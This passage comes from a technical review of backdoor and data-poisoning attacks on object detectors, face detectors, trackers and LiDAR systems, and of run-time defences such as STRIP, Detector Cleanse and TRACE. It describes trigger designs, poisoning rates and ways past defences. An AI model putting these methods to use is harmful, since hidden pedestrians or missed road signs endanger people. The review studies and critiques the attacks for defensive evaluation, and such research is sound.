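In one version of the attack, the sign affects only the car beside it, and only while the sign's temperature is in a chosen range. In the other, it affects every car within a radius in the image, which grows as the sign gets warmer. The attacker supplies poisoned data but does not control training. At first, signs at the wrong temperature still set off the backdoor more than half the time in digital tests. Yin and colleagues solved this by adding training images with the sign at the wrong temperature and the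 cars correctly annotated. For the car-park trial, 15% of the training images showed an active sign and 5% an inactive one.

They filmed the first version from a vehicle driving through a car park (472 frames with the sign) and the second from the roadside at a car park and an intersection (488 frames). The detector was YOLOv5. The table shows the share of cars it missed among those that met the attacker's condition and among those that did not.

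| Condition for the attack | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Sign beside the car at 26.6 °C or below | 98.4% | 8.7% |
| Sign beside the car at 36.8 °C or above | 95.7% | 9.4% |
| Sign at 26.6 °C, car within 400 pixels | 95.6% | 6.6% |
| Sign at 36.8 °C, car within 600 pixels | 97.9% | 6.4% |

Making the detector label the cars as people worked about equally well, at 94% to 98%. In digital tests of this relabelling, Faster R-CNN was somewhat harder to attack than YOLOv5. With a sign on the car, its ASR was 90% to 92%, compared with 97% for YOLOv5. With a sign nearby, its ASR was 82% to 84%.

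These rates probably overstate how well the sign would work elsewhere. Yin and colleagues split their clean frames nine to one between training and validation, so both sets come from the same recordings, and the frames with the sign probably do too. A test frame may therefore be almost identical to a training frame. Both trials also took place at air temperatures of 30 to 32 °C. A sign's temperature changes with the weather, and in winter every unheated sign of this kind would be in the range "26.6 °C or below".

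### Missed frames and missed people

The frame counts make all these trials look larger than they are. At 60 frames per second, the 11,800 frames of the first T-shirt study last three minutes and 17 seconds. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the sample size is closer to 19 than to 11,800. The wearers were a few volunteers who knew where the phone was and mostly walked towards it. Apart from a brief trial with a hat, the shirt studies tested two triggers, and three of the four papers have authors in common and used the same shirt.

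The share of frames in which the detector misses a person also doesn't measure whether that person gets past the camera. Suppose someone in a trigger shirt is in view for 8 seconds at 60 frames per second, and the detector misses them in 98% of the 480 frames. It still detects them in about 10 frames, so the attack fails if a single detection raises the alarm. If errors were independent between frames, the chance of missing the person in all 480 would be 0.98<sup>480</sup>, or about 1 in 16,000.

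Few operators would want an alarm that goes off after a single detection, because a detector that wrongly reports a person in one frame out of a thousand would cause 216 false alarms an hour. Trackers, which link detections from frame to frame into a path for each object, often wait for several detections in a row before they start a path. Suppose the system needs three. At the same 98% ASR, and with independent errors, the chance that the detector finds the person in three consecutive frames out of the 480 is about 0.4%, so the intruder almost certainly gets through.

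The errors are not actually independent, because a detector finds the wearer when the bear is hidden, distant or badly lit, and these conditions last for many frames. The video of the wearer walking away is the extreme case, with 656 detections in 661 frames. If the ten detections in the example all come from one moment when an arm covers the bear, they are consecutive, and the system that needs three in a row also raises the alarm.

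The frame rate also matters, because a system that analyses only every twelfth frame processes 40 frames in those 8 seconds. If errors are independent, it has a 45% chance of never detecting the person. If the ten detections are consecutive, the system analyses at least one of those frames five times out of six, so the chance of never detecting the person falls to 17%.

The shirt studies do not report when the misses occurred within each video, but their tables show how many videos had the wearer missed in every counted frame. In the study by Ma and colleagues, this happened in 13 of 18 videos for YOLOv3, 11 for YOLOv4 and 14 for CenterNet. After retraining, it happened in 4 of 16 videos for CenterNet, all of them filmed at close range. For the three recommended sets of poisoned images in *TransCAB*, the counts were 2, 6 and 4 of 16 videos. In the study by Qian and colleagues, the count was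 zero of nine, because the detector found the wearer in 22% of frames even in the attack's most successful video. If one detection is enough for an alarm, these counts measure the danger better than the average ASR does.

### Backdoors in trackers and face detectors

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the tracker. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) attacked Siamese trackers, which start from a picture of one target and search each new frame for the region with the most similar features. They alternated between training the tracker to work normally on clean video and training it to push the features of a target with the trigger away from those of the same target without it.

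Li, Zhong and colleagues report that a target can escape a Siamese tracker by showing the trigger in only one or a few frames, both in digital tests and in front of a camera. The attacker does not need to stay hidden for 480 frames in a row, because a tracker that has lost its target may never find it again. However, a Siamese tracker follows an object that someone has already selected. Many surveillance systems instead link the detections of everyone in view, and these can resume tracking a person who briefly goes undetected once the detector finds them again.

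Face recognition systems begin with a detector that finds faces and marks the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) demonstrate two backdoors aimed at this step in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, and know of no earlier ones. One makes the detector report a face wherever the trigger appears. The other rotates the marked points by 30 degrees. The system uses these points to straighten the face, so its later stages receive a crooked face that they were not trained to handle. This second attack counts as successful if the predicted points are closer to the rotated positions than to the true ones.

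A face then has to pass two more networks. An antispoofing network rejects printed photographs and video replays, and a feature extractor turns the face into a list of numbers that the system compares with its database. Le Roux and colleagues measure whether an attack survives the whole sequence by multiplying three rates:

$$\text{survival rate} = \text{detected} \times \text{accepted as live} \times \text{falsely matched}$$

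If the detector finds 98% of the triggered faces, the antispoofing network accepts 70% of those, and half of the accepted faces produce a false match, the survival rate is 34%. An attack that almost always succeeds at the detector can therefore fail about two times out of three across the whole pipeline.

The study of whole face recognition systems tested 15 attacks on 20 combinations of networks, using 4,096 images of 256 people, and found that a backdoor in a single network can be enough to defeat the whole system. In several of the attacks, an accomplice with legitimate access first registers while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it afterwards can pass as that person. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) treats the two attacks on the detector separately and proposes countermeasures. The study of whole systems covers only impersonation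 and does not test avoiding detection, which would not help someone at a gate that opens only for a face in its database.

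## Road trials with signs, vehicles and LiDAR

In most of the filmed trials with people, the camera stood still or moved at walking pace. A car's camera moves much faster, and a trigger on a traffic sign may be only a few pixels wide until the car is close. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors under these conditions in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, using videos from moving cars and drones.

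Doan and colleagues attacked traffic-sign and vehicle detectors. In their published clips, a physical trigger makes the detector misclassify give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. They also show stop, give-way, T-junction, right-turn and 80 km/h signs disappearing from the detector's output.

### Why stamped triggers fail on real signs

Doan and colleagues found that stamping a digital trigger onto training photographs works for classifiers but does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world.

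The trigger's small size in the image is probably part of the reason. Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60° view, a sign is 75 cm wide and the trigger is a tenth of that. At 30 metres the sign is about 42 pixels wide and the trigger 4. At 10 metres they are 125 and 12 pixels wide, and a car at 60 km/h covers the 20 metres between in 1.2 seconds. Motion also blurs the real trigger, so a detector trained on stamped triggers may learn a pattern that the camera never records. Sign classification is easier because the classifier usually receives a cropped picture that the sign fills.

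Doan and colleagues' own method, MORPHING, uses photographs of real triggers. As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, MORPHING divides a training image into a grid and inserts extra objects carrying the trigger into empty cells. The attacker has to prepare a separate collection of these objects, and the scenes need enough empty space to hold them. The poisoning rate is the chance that an empty cell receives an object, so at a rate of 10% an image with 20 empty cells gains two objects on average.

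Doan and colleagues call the method "remarkably successful". They report that physical triggers worked just as well when the poisoned images had correct annotations or contained only an invisible trigger. The existing defences they tested did not protect the detectors.

### A second test on the same signs

Dunnett and colleagues later compared several attacks using Doan and colleagues' images of real signs. They trained four detectors on street photographs from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, with a blue square as the trigger, and tested them on real signs with a physical blue square. They trained separate models for a square high on the sign, low on it, and in both places. The table gives the misclassification results, averaged over these three cases. Each cell shows the ASR (the share of signs reported as the attacker's class), then the TDR (the share still detected as their true class).

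| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (BadDet) | 80% / 81% | 94% / 99% | 80% / 22% | 82% / 22% |
| MORPHING | 77% / 83% | 76% / 84% | 42% / 34% | 74% / 30% |
| BadDet+ | 85% / 44% | 90% / 27% | 82% / 19% | 68% / 31% |

These results only partly support the claim that stamped triggers fail. BadDet, which uses only stamped triggers, made every detector report the wrong class on at least 80% of real signs. Faster R-CNN also reported the true class 99% of the time, so the attack replaced the label on at most 1% of signs. But it replaced the label on at least 58% of signs with DINO and 60% with YOLOv5.

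The evidence for disappearance is closer to Doan and colleagues' findings. The next table shows the share of signs each detector missed, first with stamped triggers, then with physical ones.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, with boxes deleted | 59% / 15% | 4% / 0.5% | 94% / 70% | 65% / 36% |
| MORPHING | 13% / 15% | 13% / 8% | 64% / 55% | 54% / 51% |
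| BadDet+ | 94% / 60% | 95% / 62% | 98% / 85% | 93% / 66% |

Luo and colleagues' attack on FCOS lost three quarters of its effect when the trigger became a real object. BadDet+ lost between 13 and 34 percentage points, even though its attacker controls training. Faster R-CNN missed only 0.5% of the signs when the attack failed, so the signs were not hard to detect.

MORPHING lost less than ten points on every detector, and its misclassification rates were higher on real signs than on stamped ones, as expected of an attack that learns from photographed triggers. But its rates were low to begin with. It hid only 8% of real signs from Faster R-CNN, and its misclassification ASR was below BadDet's on all four detectors. These results are well below those Doan and colleagues describe, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Dunnett and colleagues changed MORPHING's disappearance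 attack to hide any sign instead of one chosen type, and grouped the signs into broad classes.

On YOLOv5, Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, BadDet+, did worse than BadDet. It gave the wrong class less often (68% against 82%) and left the true class in place more often (31% against 22%). They explain that YOLOv5's ordinary loss already suppresses the true class strongly, so an additional penalty can drive the scores to extremes and make the network overfit its training images. They had already reduced the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.001 for this detector, and conclude that zero would have been best.

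The physical dataset only had blue squares as triggers, which may have made BadDet+ less effective. In digital tests on FCOS and DINO, squares in other colours mostly worked better. FCOS missed 84% of signs with a blue square and 96% with a green one.

### What a few passes by a sign can measure

Driving past a sign tests whether a trigger still works when a camera films it at changing distances and in real light. Researchers can also compare attacks fairly by running several detectors on the same footage. But these drives give a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed on the road. As in the T-shirt trials, the number of frames overstates the sample size, and the numbers of signs, places and days matter more.

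An average over frames also does not show where in the approach the detector failed. Suppose a stop sign is in view for 60 frames and the detector misses it in 62% of them, the rate for BadDet+ on Faster R-CNN. It still finds the sign in about 23 frames. The car has ample warning if these are spread over the whole approach, but if they all come in the last 10 metres, a car at 60 km/h cannot stop in time, since it needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road. To tell these cases apart, a study has to report the distance at which the detector first finds the sign.

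Staging also adds bias, because researchers choose the road and place the trigger where they expect it to work. Even so, success rates can be modest. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used traffic cones to trigger a backdoor in a model that detects lane markings rather than objects. On four closed roads, by day and night, the attack worked in 57% of 100 images, less often than in simulation. The paper attributes the gap to the model not having been retrained on real scenes. Adding artificial rain, blur or occlusion to the images lowered the rate to 45–49%. Even if the 100 images were independent, the 57% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

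A trigger that stays on a public sign would affect every passing car with the backdoor, and someone might notice it. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink so that the attacker can choose when the trigger is active. It reports successful physical tests on traffic-sign systems, including object detectors, and finds several possible defences ineffective. None of these trials can show whether a missed sign would cause a crash, because that depends on the rest of the car.

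### A mug from every side

Zhang and colleagues had shown with a basketball that a solid object can work as a trigger from angles at which a flat pattern fails. *DETOUR*, from April 2026, applies this idea using photographs of its mug from many angles. The attacker controls the training of a DETR model and publishes the model for others to download.

In a preliminary test with a patch, the researchers alternated between two training positions instead of using one. This raised the success rate, averaged over the whole image, from 6% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the two positions. They concluded that training with many positions could make the trigger work almost anywhere, and the mug results support this. Enlarging the mug from 50 to 70 pixels lowered the average success rate by only one to eight percentage points.

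These results are still digital, since no camera filmed the mug in a scene with the objects under attack. The scoring for misclassification is also lenient, because an image counts as a successful attack if just one object is mislabelled. The attack altered 30% of the training images for misclassification and 70% for disappearance, so it is better suited to an attacker who trains the model than to one who contributes a few photographs. *DETOUR* tests no defences and no detector other than DETR.

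### People under umbrellas

The composite attack of Lin and colleagues used a person under an umbrella as the trigger. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) turns that idea into a rule about bounding boxes, so that a program can find suitable images in an existing dataset. The attacker needs only the annotations and changes no pixels, so a company that outsources only its annotation would be exposed.

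To choose a pair of classes, the attacker scores how often their boxes overlap and by how much. For a person *p* and an umbrella *u*, with vertical positions measured downwards from the top of the image, the rule is

$$\text{top}_u < \text{top}_p < \text{bottom}_u,\qquad \text{left}_u < \text{left}_p,\qquad \text{right}_p < \text{right}_u$$

The rule is met when the person's head is level with the umbrella and the umbrella extends past the person on both sides. If the umbrella's box runs from 100 to 220 pixels across and from 50 to 110 down, a person whose box runs from 130 to 190 across and starts at 90 down meets the rule. If the person steps 35 pixels to the right, their box ends at 225, past the umbrella's right edge, and the backdoor should stay inactive.

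In COCO, 1,779 of the 118,287 training images contain such a pair of a person and an umbrella. Zhao and colleagues relabelled these people as stop signs or deleted their boxes, then fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 with default settings. They could also attack both objects at once, for example by relabelling the person as a stop sign and the umbrella as a boat. The attack was reliable only when more than about 0.9% of the training images contained the chosen arrangement. An attacker who cannot add images therefore has to find an arrangement that is already common in the training data.

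The models were tested on nine iPhone videos of people with umbrellas, none filmed from a car. In six videos, the umbrella stayed overhead while the distance, angle or light varied. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of position.

| Test | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella overhead: person mislabelled / missed | 99.7% / 99.7% | 99.2% / 98.8% |
| Umbrella moving, rule met: person mislabelled / missed | 98.0% / 95.4% | 96.6% / 95.9% |
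| Umbrella moving, rule not met: person mislabelled / missed | 1.1% / 0.5% | 3.9% / 1.6% |

The figures are shares of frames, averaged over videos. They include views from every side and distances up to 17 metres, conditions in which a picture on a T-shirt would not work. Most errors occurred when the boxes were close to the limits of the rule. In one video, YOLOv8 mislabelled the person in 11% of the frames where it should have behaved normally. The nine videos last less than five minutes in total and show only a few people and umbrellas. Zhao and colleagues do not report a TDR, so some people labelled as stop signs may also have had a correct box.

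The disappearance result adds to the evidence that poisoning the data alone can make a detector miss a single class, since altering the labels in 1.5% of the images was enough.

Distance may still limit the attack. YOLOv3 predicts on coarse, medium and fine grids. Zhao and colleagues saw the backdoor's effect on the medium grid but not on the fine one, probably because each fine cell draws on too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella. The fine grid handles small objects, so the backdoor might not work on distant pedestrians. The attack still worked at 17 metres, but that is close range for a car.

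Like the basketball, an umbrella can set off the backdoor by accident and expose it. About 75 of COCO's 5,000 validation images would contain the trigger if it is as common there as in the training set. mAP on that set fell by less than one point, so a standard test would not reveal the problem, though a test on photographs of people in the rain would.

Zhao and colleagues tried two defences. Detector Cleanse, which Chan and colleagues proposed, pastes pieces of other objects over a detection and flags it if the class scores change unusually. It caught five of 30 mislabelled people and one of 30 who had disappeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the pasted pieces disturb the arrangement that forms the trigger. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction most, showed no suspicious spot. Zhao and colleagues also claim that the attack evades DJANGO, a method that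 searches a model for a trigger pattern, because DJANGO looks for a small, fixed pattern and this trigger has none. They give no test result to support this claim.

### Turning non-maximum suppression into a weapon

Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom*, also use the arrangement of objects as the trigger, but they exploit non-maximum suppression (NMS), the filter that removes duplicate boxes. The attacker controls training and makes the detector produce an extra, false box next to each object of the victim class. NMS normally deletes the false box, but when another object overlaps the victim, NMS deletes the true box instead and the false one can survive.

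This depends on the order of the scores. *Phantom* adds a term to the training loss that penalises the network unless

$$\text{score}_{\text{trigger}} > \text{score}_{\text{victim}} > \text{score}_{\text{false box}}$$

Suppose a sheep is the victim, a person is the trigger and the false box has the label "dog". All three boxes are equally tall and 60 pixels wide, and NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.5. The dog box lies 15 pixels to the right of the sheep's box, which gives an IoU of 0.6. With no person nearby, the sheep's box has the higher score, so NMS deletes the dog box. When a person stands 15 pixels to the left of the sheep, the person's box has the highest score and an IoU of 0.6 with the sheep's box, so NMS deletes the sheep's box. The dog box stays because its IoU with the person's box is only 0.33.

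If the false box keeps the label "sheep", the detector reports the sheep in the wrong place. If there is no false box, the detector misses the sheep. If there are two false boxes, one on each side, the detector reports objects that are not there. All three effects require non-maximum suppression (NMS) to compare boxes of different classes.

On four recent YOLO versions, the attacks succeeded in 78% to 89% of cases on COCO and 91% to 98% on VOC, while clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by at most 0.6 points. All 16 COCO rates are multiples of 1/65, so each probably comes from only 65 test cases, and the highest and lowest rates would then differ by seven cases.

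The physical tests used real cars and pedestrians outdoors. When a person and a car overlapped enough, the detector labelled the person as a pizza or did not detect them. *Phantom* describes the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances but gives no success rates or number of trials.

The paper acknowledges that the attack is highly sensitive to the trigger's size and position, and geometry suggests why. If a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide stands in front of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, their boxes have an IoU of about 0.27. Moving the car farther back raises this to at most about a third, so with an NMS threshold of 0.5, the car's box would never delete the pedestrian's. Either the demonstrations used a lower threshold or the network itself had learned to suppress the pedestrian's score.

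Huo and colleagues report that Phantom remains effective under existing defences. One countermeasure is to change non-maximum suppression (NMS), the filter that deletes overlapping boxes. Soft-NMS lowers their scores instead, and other versions take the distance between boxes into account. *Phantom* reports, again without figures, that the attack survived these changes because all of them still favour the box with the higher score. The attack does not work on DETR, which has no NMS, and the default version of YOLO26 should resist it for the same reason.

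### A reflective plate for LiDAR

LiDAR sensors send out laser pulses and calculate distances from the time the reflections take to return. This produces a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. A detector looks for objects in the cloud and draws three-dimensional boxes around them. A printed pattern makes a poor trigger because LiDAR does not record colour. Earlier attackers used shapes, such as a large ball on a car's roof.

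*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) uses a material as the trigger. A metal plate of 20 by 30 centimetres, coated with titanium dioxide paint and covered with "Baby on Board" stickers, is placed on a car's rear window. The plate costs less than $10 and stands out because the glass reflects few LiDAR pulses. The attacker poisons 15% of the training data without controlling training, and either shrinks the bounding box around the triggered car or deletes the box.

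They chose the paint because it scatters light in many directions. Polished metal reflects strongly when the laser hits it head-on, but at an angle it sends most of the light away from the sensor. Their scoring formula for materials therefore gives scattered light a weight of 0.8 and mirror-like reflection 0.2.

To poison the training data, they simulated the plate as a patch of points. The brightness of a rough surface normally depends on the angles of the incoming and outgoing light, which the attacker does not know in advance. They averaged over these angles and obtained

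$$R \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

Here *ρ* is the share of light that the surface scatters, and *A* and *B* depend on its roughness. For a roughness of 0.3, the term in brackets is 0.99, so the brightness is close to *ρ*/π. The simulation also reduces the number of points with distance, because a real plate at twice the distance receives about half as many pulses across and half as many down.

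Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the detectors on KITTI, a public dataset of driving scenes, and tested them on about 500 outdoor recordings of a car with the physical trigger. The table shows the ASR for shrinking the car's bounding box. They re-implemented the older attacks themselves, using the stickered plate instead of the original triggers.

| Detector | BadLiDet | Attack with a ball, adapted | MOBA | MOBA without simulated brightness |
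|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 50% | 43% | 94% | 84% |
| SECOND | 40% | 34% | 94% | 57% |
| PointPillars | 46% | 40% | 90% | 53% |

The ASR here is the proportion by which the boxes shrink, so 94% need not mean that the attack worked on 94% of cars. For disappearance, the ASR is the share of boxes that vanish, and it was 95% on VoxelNet. The paper reports a drop of 10 to 15 points when parts of the simulation are left out, but the drop reached 37 points on two of the detectors without simulated brightness.

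Other materials did worse on a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96% for titanium dioxide, 78% for copper, 37% for aluminium and about 50% for three paper versions. Reflectivity may not explain the whole difference, because plain white paper scatters near-infrared light well, although Chaturvedi and colleagues treat paper as non-reflective.

The evidence for the detailed brightness model is also weaker than it first appears. Training with random brightness gave an ASR of 92%, compared with 96% for the model. All the rates in that comparison correspond to multiples of 1/49, so if they come from 49 tests, the two methods differ by two cases. A fixed brightness of 0.5 gave 80%, which suggests that choosing the wrong fixed value lowers the ASR more than replacing the model with random brightness.

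### Cameras and LiDAR together

Car makers often combine sensors, hoping that one will compensate for another's errors. MVX-Net, the combined detector in these tests, merges camera features with LiDAR points in a single network. Chaturvedi and colleagues added the trigger only to the LiDAR part of the training data. The attack success rate still reached 96% on real recordings, slightly higher than on any of the LiDAR-only detectors.

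A clean camera image did not prevent the error because the network had learned from false boxes how to combine the two inputs. A trigger in the camera image may also work. In 2024 largely the same team presented BadFusion, which hides its trigger there to mislead a detector of three-dimensional objects. BadFusion reached an ASR of 63% in the *MOBA* tests, but those tests used a modified version with a trigger in the LiDAR data, so the figure does not measure the original attack.

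A car could instead run separate camera and LiDAR detectors and compare their results. A backdoor in the LiDAR detector would leave the camera detector's output unchanged, and the outcome would depend on which result the car uses when the two differ. The *MOBA* experiments do not include such a system.

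## Run-time defences that screen or clean images

A user who must rely on a detector of unknown origin, and cannot inspect or retrain it, can still screen or clean its input images. Screening tests each image for signs of a trigger and rejects suspicious ones. Cleaning alters every image so that a trigger no longer works. Both methods come from image classification, and both were much less effective when researchers first applied them to detectors.

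### STRIP: blending images to expose a trigger

Most backdoors in classifiers work on any image that contains the trigger. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this strength against the attacker. If they blended a handwritten 8 with pictures of other digits, the network gave varied and uncertain answers. If the 8 carried the trigger, the network kept answering "7", the attacker's class, whatever they blended into it. STRIP therefore blends each incoming image with *N* others and measures the network's average uncertainty, or entropy:

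$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here *y<sub>n,i</sub>* is the probability the network gives to class *i* for blend *n*. The entropy is 0 if the network is always certain and 1 if it always splits its probability evenly between two classes. STRIP rejects an image if its entropy is below a set limit. The user chooses this limit using only clean images, for instance so that 1% of them fall below it.

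At that setting, STRIP caught every triggered image in the tests on small photographs and traffic signs. With one of two triggers on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of triggered images, more than the "less than 1%" that Gao and colleagues report overall. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and added 6.1 milliseconds to a processing time of 4.6 milliseconds.

A detector makes a separate prediction for each box, so Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP by averaging the predictions' entropy, a measure of uncertainty, over all the boxes in an image. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the adapted test missed at least 30% of triggered images in each of their four attacks on Faster R-CNN with VOC photographs.

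Averaging entropy across boxes explains part of STRIP's failure. Suppose an image has ten boxes, nine with an entropy of 1 and one, caused by a trigger, with an entropy of 0. The average is 0.9, which a clean image could easily have. But averaging doesn't explain why STRIP also did poorly against global misclassification, which affects every box in the image. Disappearance attacks are a separate problem because the targeted object has no box in the output.

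Gao and colleagues also trained a backdoor to work on only seven of ten classes, and concluded that STRIP could not reliably detect it without examples of triggered images. This weakness matters more for detectors than for classifiers because many attacks on detectors affect only certain classes, such as those that hide only people or relabel only stop signs.

### Detector Cleanse: one test per box

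Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse in 2022 to avoid the averaging problem. For each predicted box, it takes pieces of 100 clean objects, blends them one at a time into a region of the box, and averages the entropy of the resulting class scores. It flags the image if any box has an average entropy *H* outside the range

$$m-\Delta \le H \le m+\Delta$$

The user estimates the centre *m* and the width *Δ* from clean objects, whose entropy had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15. In the main tests, *m* was 0.51 and *Δ* was about twice the standard deviation.

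The entropy range has a lower and an upper limit because some attacks lower entropy and others raise it. In a generation or misclassification attack, the trigger pushes the box so strongly towards the target class that adding a piece of a dog or a bicycle hardly changes the prediction. A box split 98 to 2 between two classes has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. In a disappearance attack, the trigger cancels the person's features without adding those of another class. The score for "person" falls and the probabilities become more even. A 60 to 40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The test can detect this attack only if the detector still outputs a weak box around the hidden person, because without a box there is no entropy to measure.

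Chan and colleagues tested 500 clean and 500 triggered images. For each attack, their published accuracy, miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to exactly 100%, so the two error rates must be shares of all 1,000 images. The table doubles them to show misses as a share of the triggered images and false alarms as a share of the clean images.

| Attack | *Δ* = 0.25: false alarms / misses | *Δ* = 0.30 | *Δ* = 0.35 |
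|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 19.6% / 5.4% | 9.8% / 8.2% | 4.8% / 12.6% |
| Regional misclassification | 20.2% / 9.8% | 10.4% / 12.4% | 4.6% / 15.0% |
| Disappearance | 20.4% / 12.6% | 10.0% / 15.4% | 4.8% / 18.0% |

Global misclassification was the hardest attack to detect. Accuracy was 82.6% at *Δ* = 0.30, so if the false-alarm rate was similar to that for the other attacks, about a quarter of triggered images went undetected. If the STRIP figures follow the same convention, STRIP missed at least 60% of triggered images while flagging 10% of clean ones.

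Some of the misses are harmless. Chan and colleagues explain that Detector Cleanse often missed an image because the attack had barely worked, for example when the score of a "hidden" person had not fallen.

False alarms are likely to be more frequent outside the benchmark, because one unusual box is enough to flag an image. If entropy follows a bell curve, 4.6% of clean boxes lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. With two objects in the image, the chance of a false alarm is then 9%, close to the measured 10%. A busy street can easily have ten objects, which raises the chance to 38%.

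Detector Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is a small pattern that survives the blending. That is probably why it missed most of the people under umbrellas in Zhao and colleagues' test, even after they narrowed the range and blended in more pieces.

### TRACE: changing the background and the foreground

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, argue that such tests disturb an image without regard to its content. Their method, TRACE, treats background and foreground separately. It needs only the detector's output, public background images and reference images of ordinary objects. Several members of the team had earlier designed the SPONGE and BLINDING attacks.

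The background test looks for false objects. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a real object changes with its surroundings. In one example, a detector recognised a banana largely by the green plants around it and lost confidence when the researchers blended in a picture of a fire. A detector's confidence in a trigger that it reports as a person doesn't depend on context this way. TRACE faintly blends 30 different backgrounds over the image, one at a time, and computes the variance of each object's confidence score. A very low variance is suspicious. In one demonstration the trigger's variance was 0.008.

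Stop signs also have very low variance, because they all look alike and the detector recognises them almost anywhere. TRACE therefore compares each low-variance object with a reference picture of its class and ignores the object if they are similar enough. Ignoring these objects could be a concern in driving, where signs are an obvious target, but TRACE did well on a dataset of synthetic traffic scenes.

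The foreground test looks for hidden objects using stop signs, which are detected steadily. TRACE pastes small pictures of a stop sign at random positions in the image and runs the detector, repeating this 50 times with new positions. On a clean image, the detector finds the pasted signs nearly everywhere. Around a disappearance trigger it misses them, because the trigger also suppresses detections next to it. If a sign covers the trigger, the detector finds the sign again, and the hidden person may reappear as well. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Island Effect". For each position, TRACE combines the changes in the sign's confidence with any newly detected objects, then computes the variance of the result over all positions.

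The final score combines both tests:

$$S = \sigma(V_{\text{foreground}}) - \sigma(V_{\text{background}}), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

*V*<sub>background</sub> is the lowest variance of any object in the image that the stop-sign filter has not removed. TRACE flags the image if *S* exceeds a threshold. A confidence score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and the second term always lies between 0.50 and 0.56. The differences can therefore be tiny, and setting the threshold takes some care, although Zhang and colleagues report that even a threshold of zero gave better average results than Detector Cleanse at its best setting.

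They measured performance mainly by AUROC, the probability that a triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The table shows the results for YOLOv5 on COCO.

| Attack | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Disappearance of people | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Disappearance of any object (Luo and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
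| Regional misclassification | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Global misclassification | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| BLINDING | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Disappearance triggered by two ordinary objects together | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

TRACE was less accurate on the other designs, with an average AUROC of 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR on the same dataset. Three more defences from classification, which corrupt the image, brighten its pixels or look for unusual frequencies, averaged between 0.46 and 0.60, at best little better than guessing.

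The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Zhang and colleagues report in their supplementary material that they had to rebuild Detector Cleanse from its description because no official code was available, and that their version of STRIP blended in random noise where the original used photographs. The Detector Cleanse rule uses the same two-sided range for every attack, both in Chan and colleagues' description and in the rebuilt version, although Zhang and colleagues object that the method needs a different criterion for each attack.

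If the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 57% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Zhang and colleagues do not report the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. They also kept only backdoors with an ASR above 90%, so the results provide little evidence about weaker ones.

The last row of the table shows a more basic limit. When the trigger is a combination of two ordinary objects, each depends on context as any real object does. AUROC for this attack fell to 0.75 on Faster R-CNN.

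An attacker who knows about TRACE and controls training can also train the detector to behave similarly on clean and triggered images. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the training loss. Raising a small penalty tenfold lowered the disappearance attack's ASR from 89% to 75% and TRACE's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.58. They count this as resistance because the attack became weaker. However, the attacker still seems to have succeeded, since the backdoor hid three objects out of four and TRACE could barely detect it.

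### From rejecting images to cleaning them

If a pedestrian is next to a trigger and the defence rejects the camera frame, the car does not detect the pedestrian in that frame, much as if the backdoor had worked. An attacker could also put up a trigger to make the car discard frames. A defence that removes the trigger and passes the image to the detector keeps the frame usable.

In classification, Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, proposed such a method, called ZIP. It first blurs the image or turns it grey to destroy the trigger, then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. The restoration relies on splitting an image *x* into two parts:

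$$x = A^{\dagger}A\,x + (I-A^{\dagger}A)\,x$$

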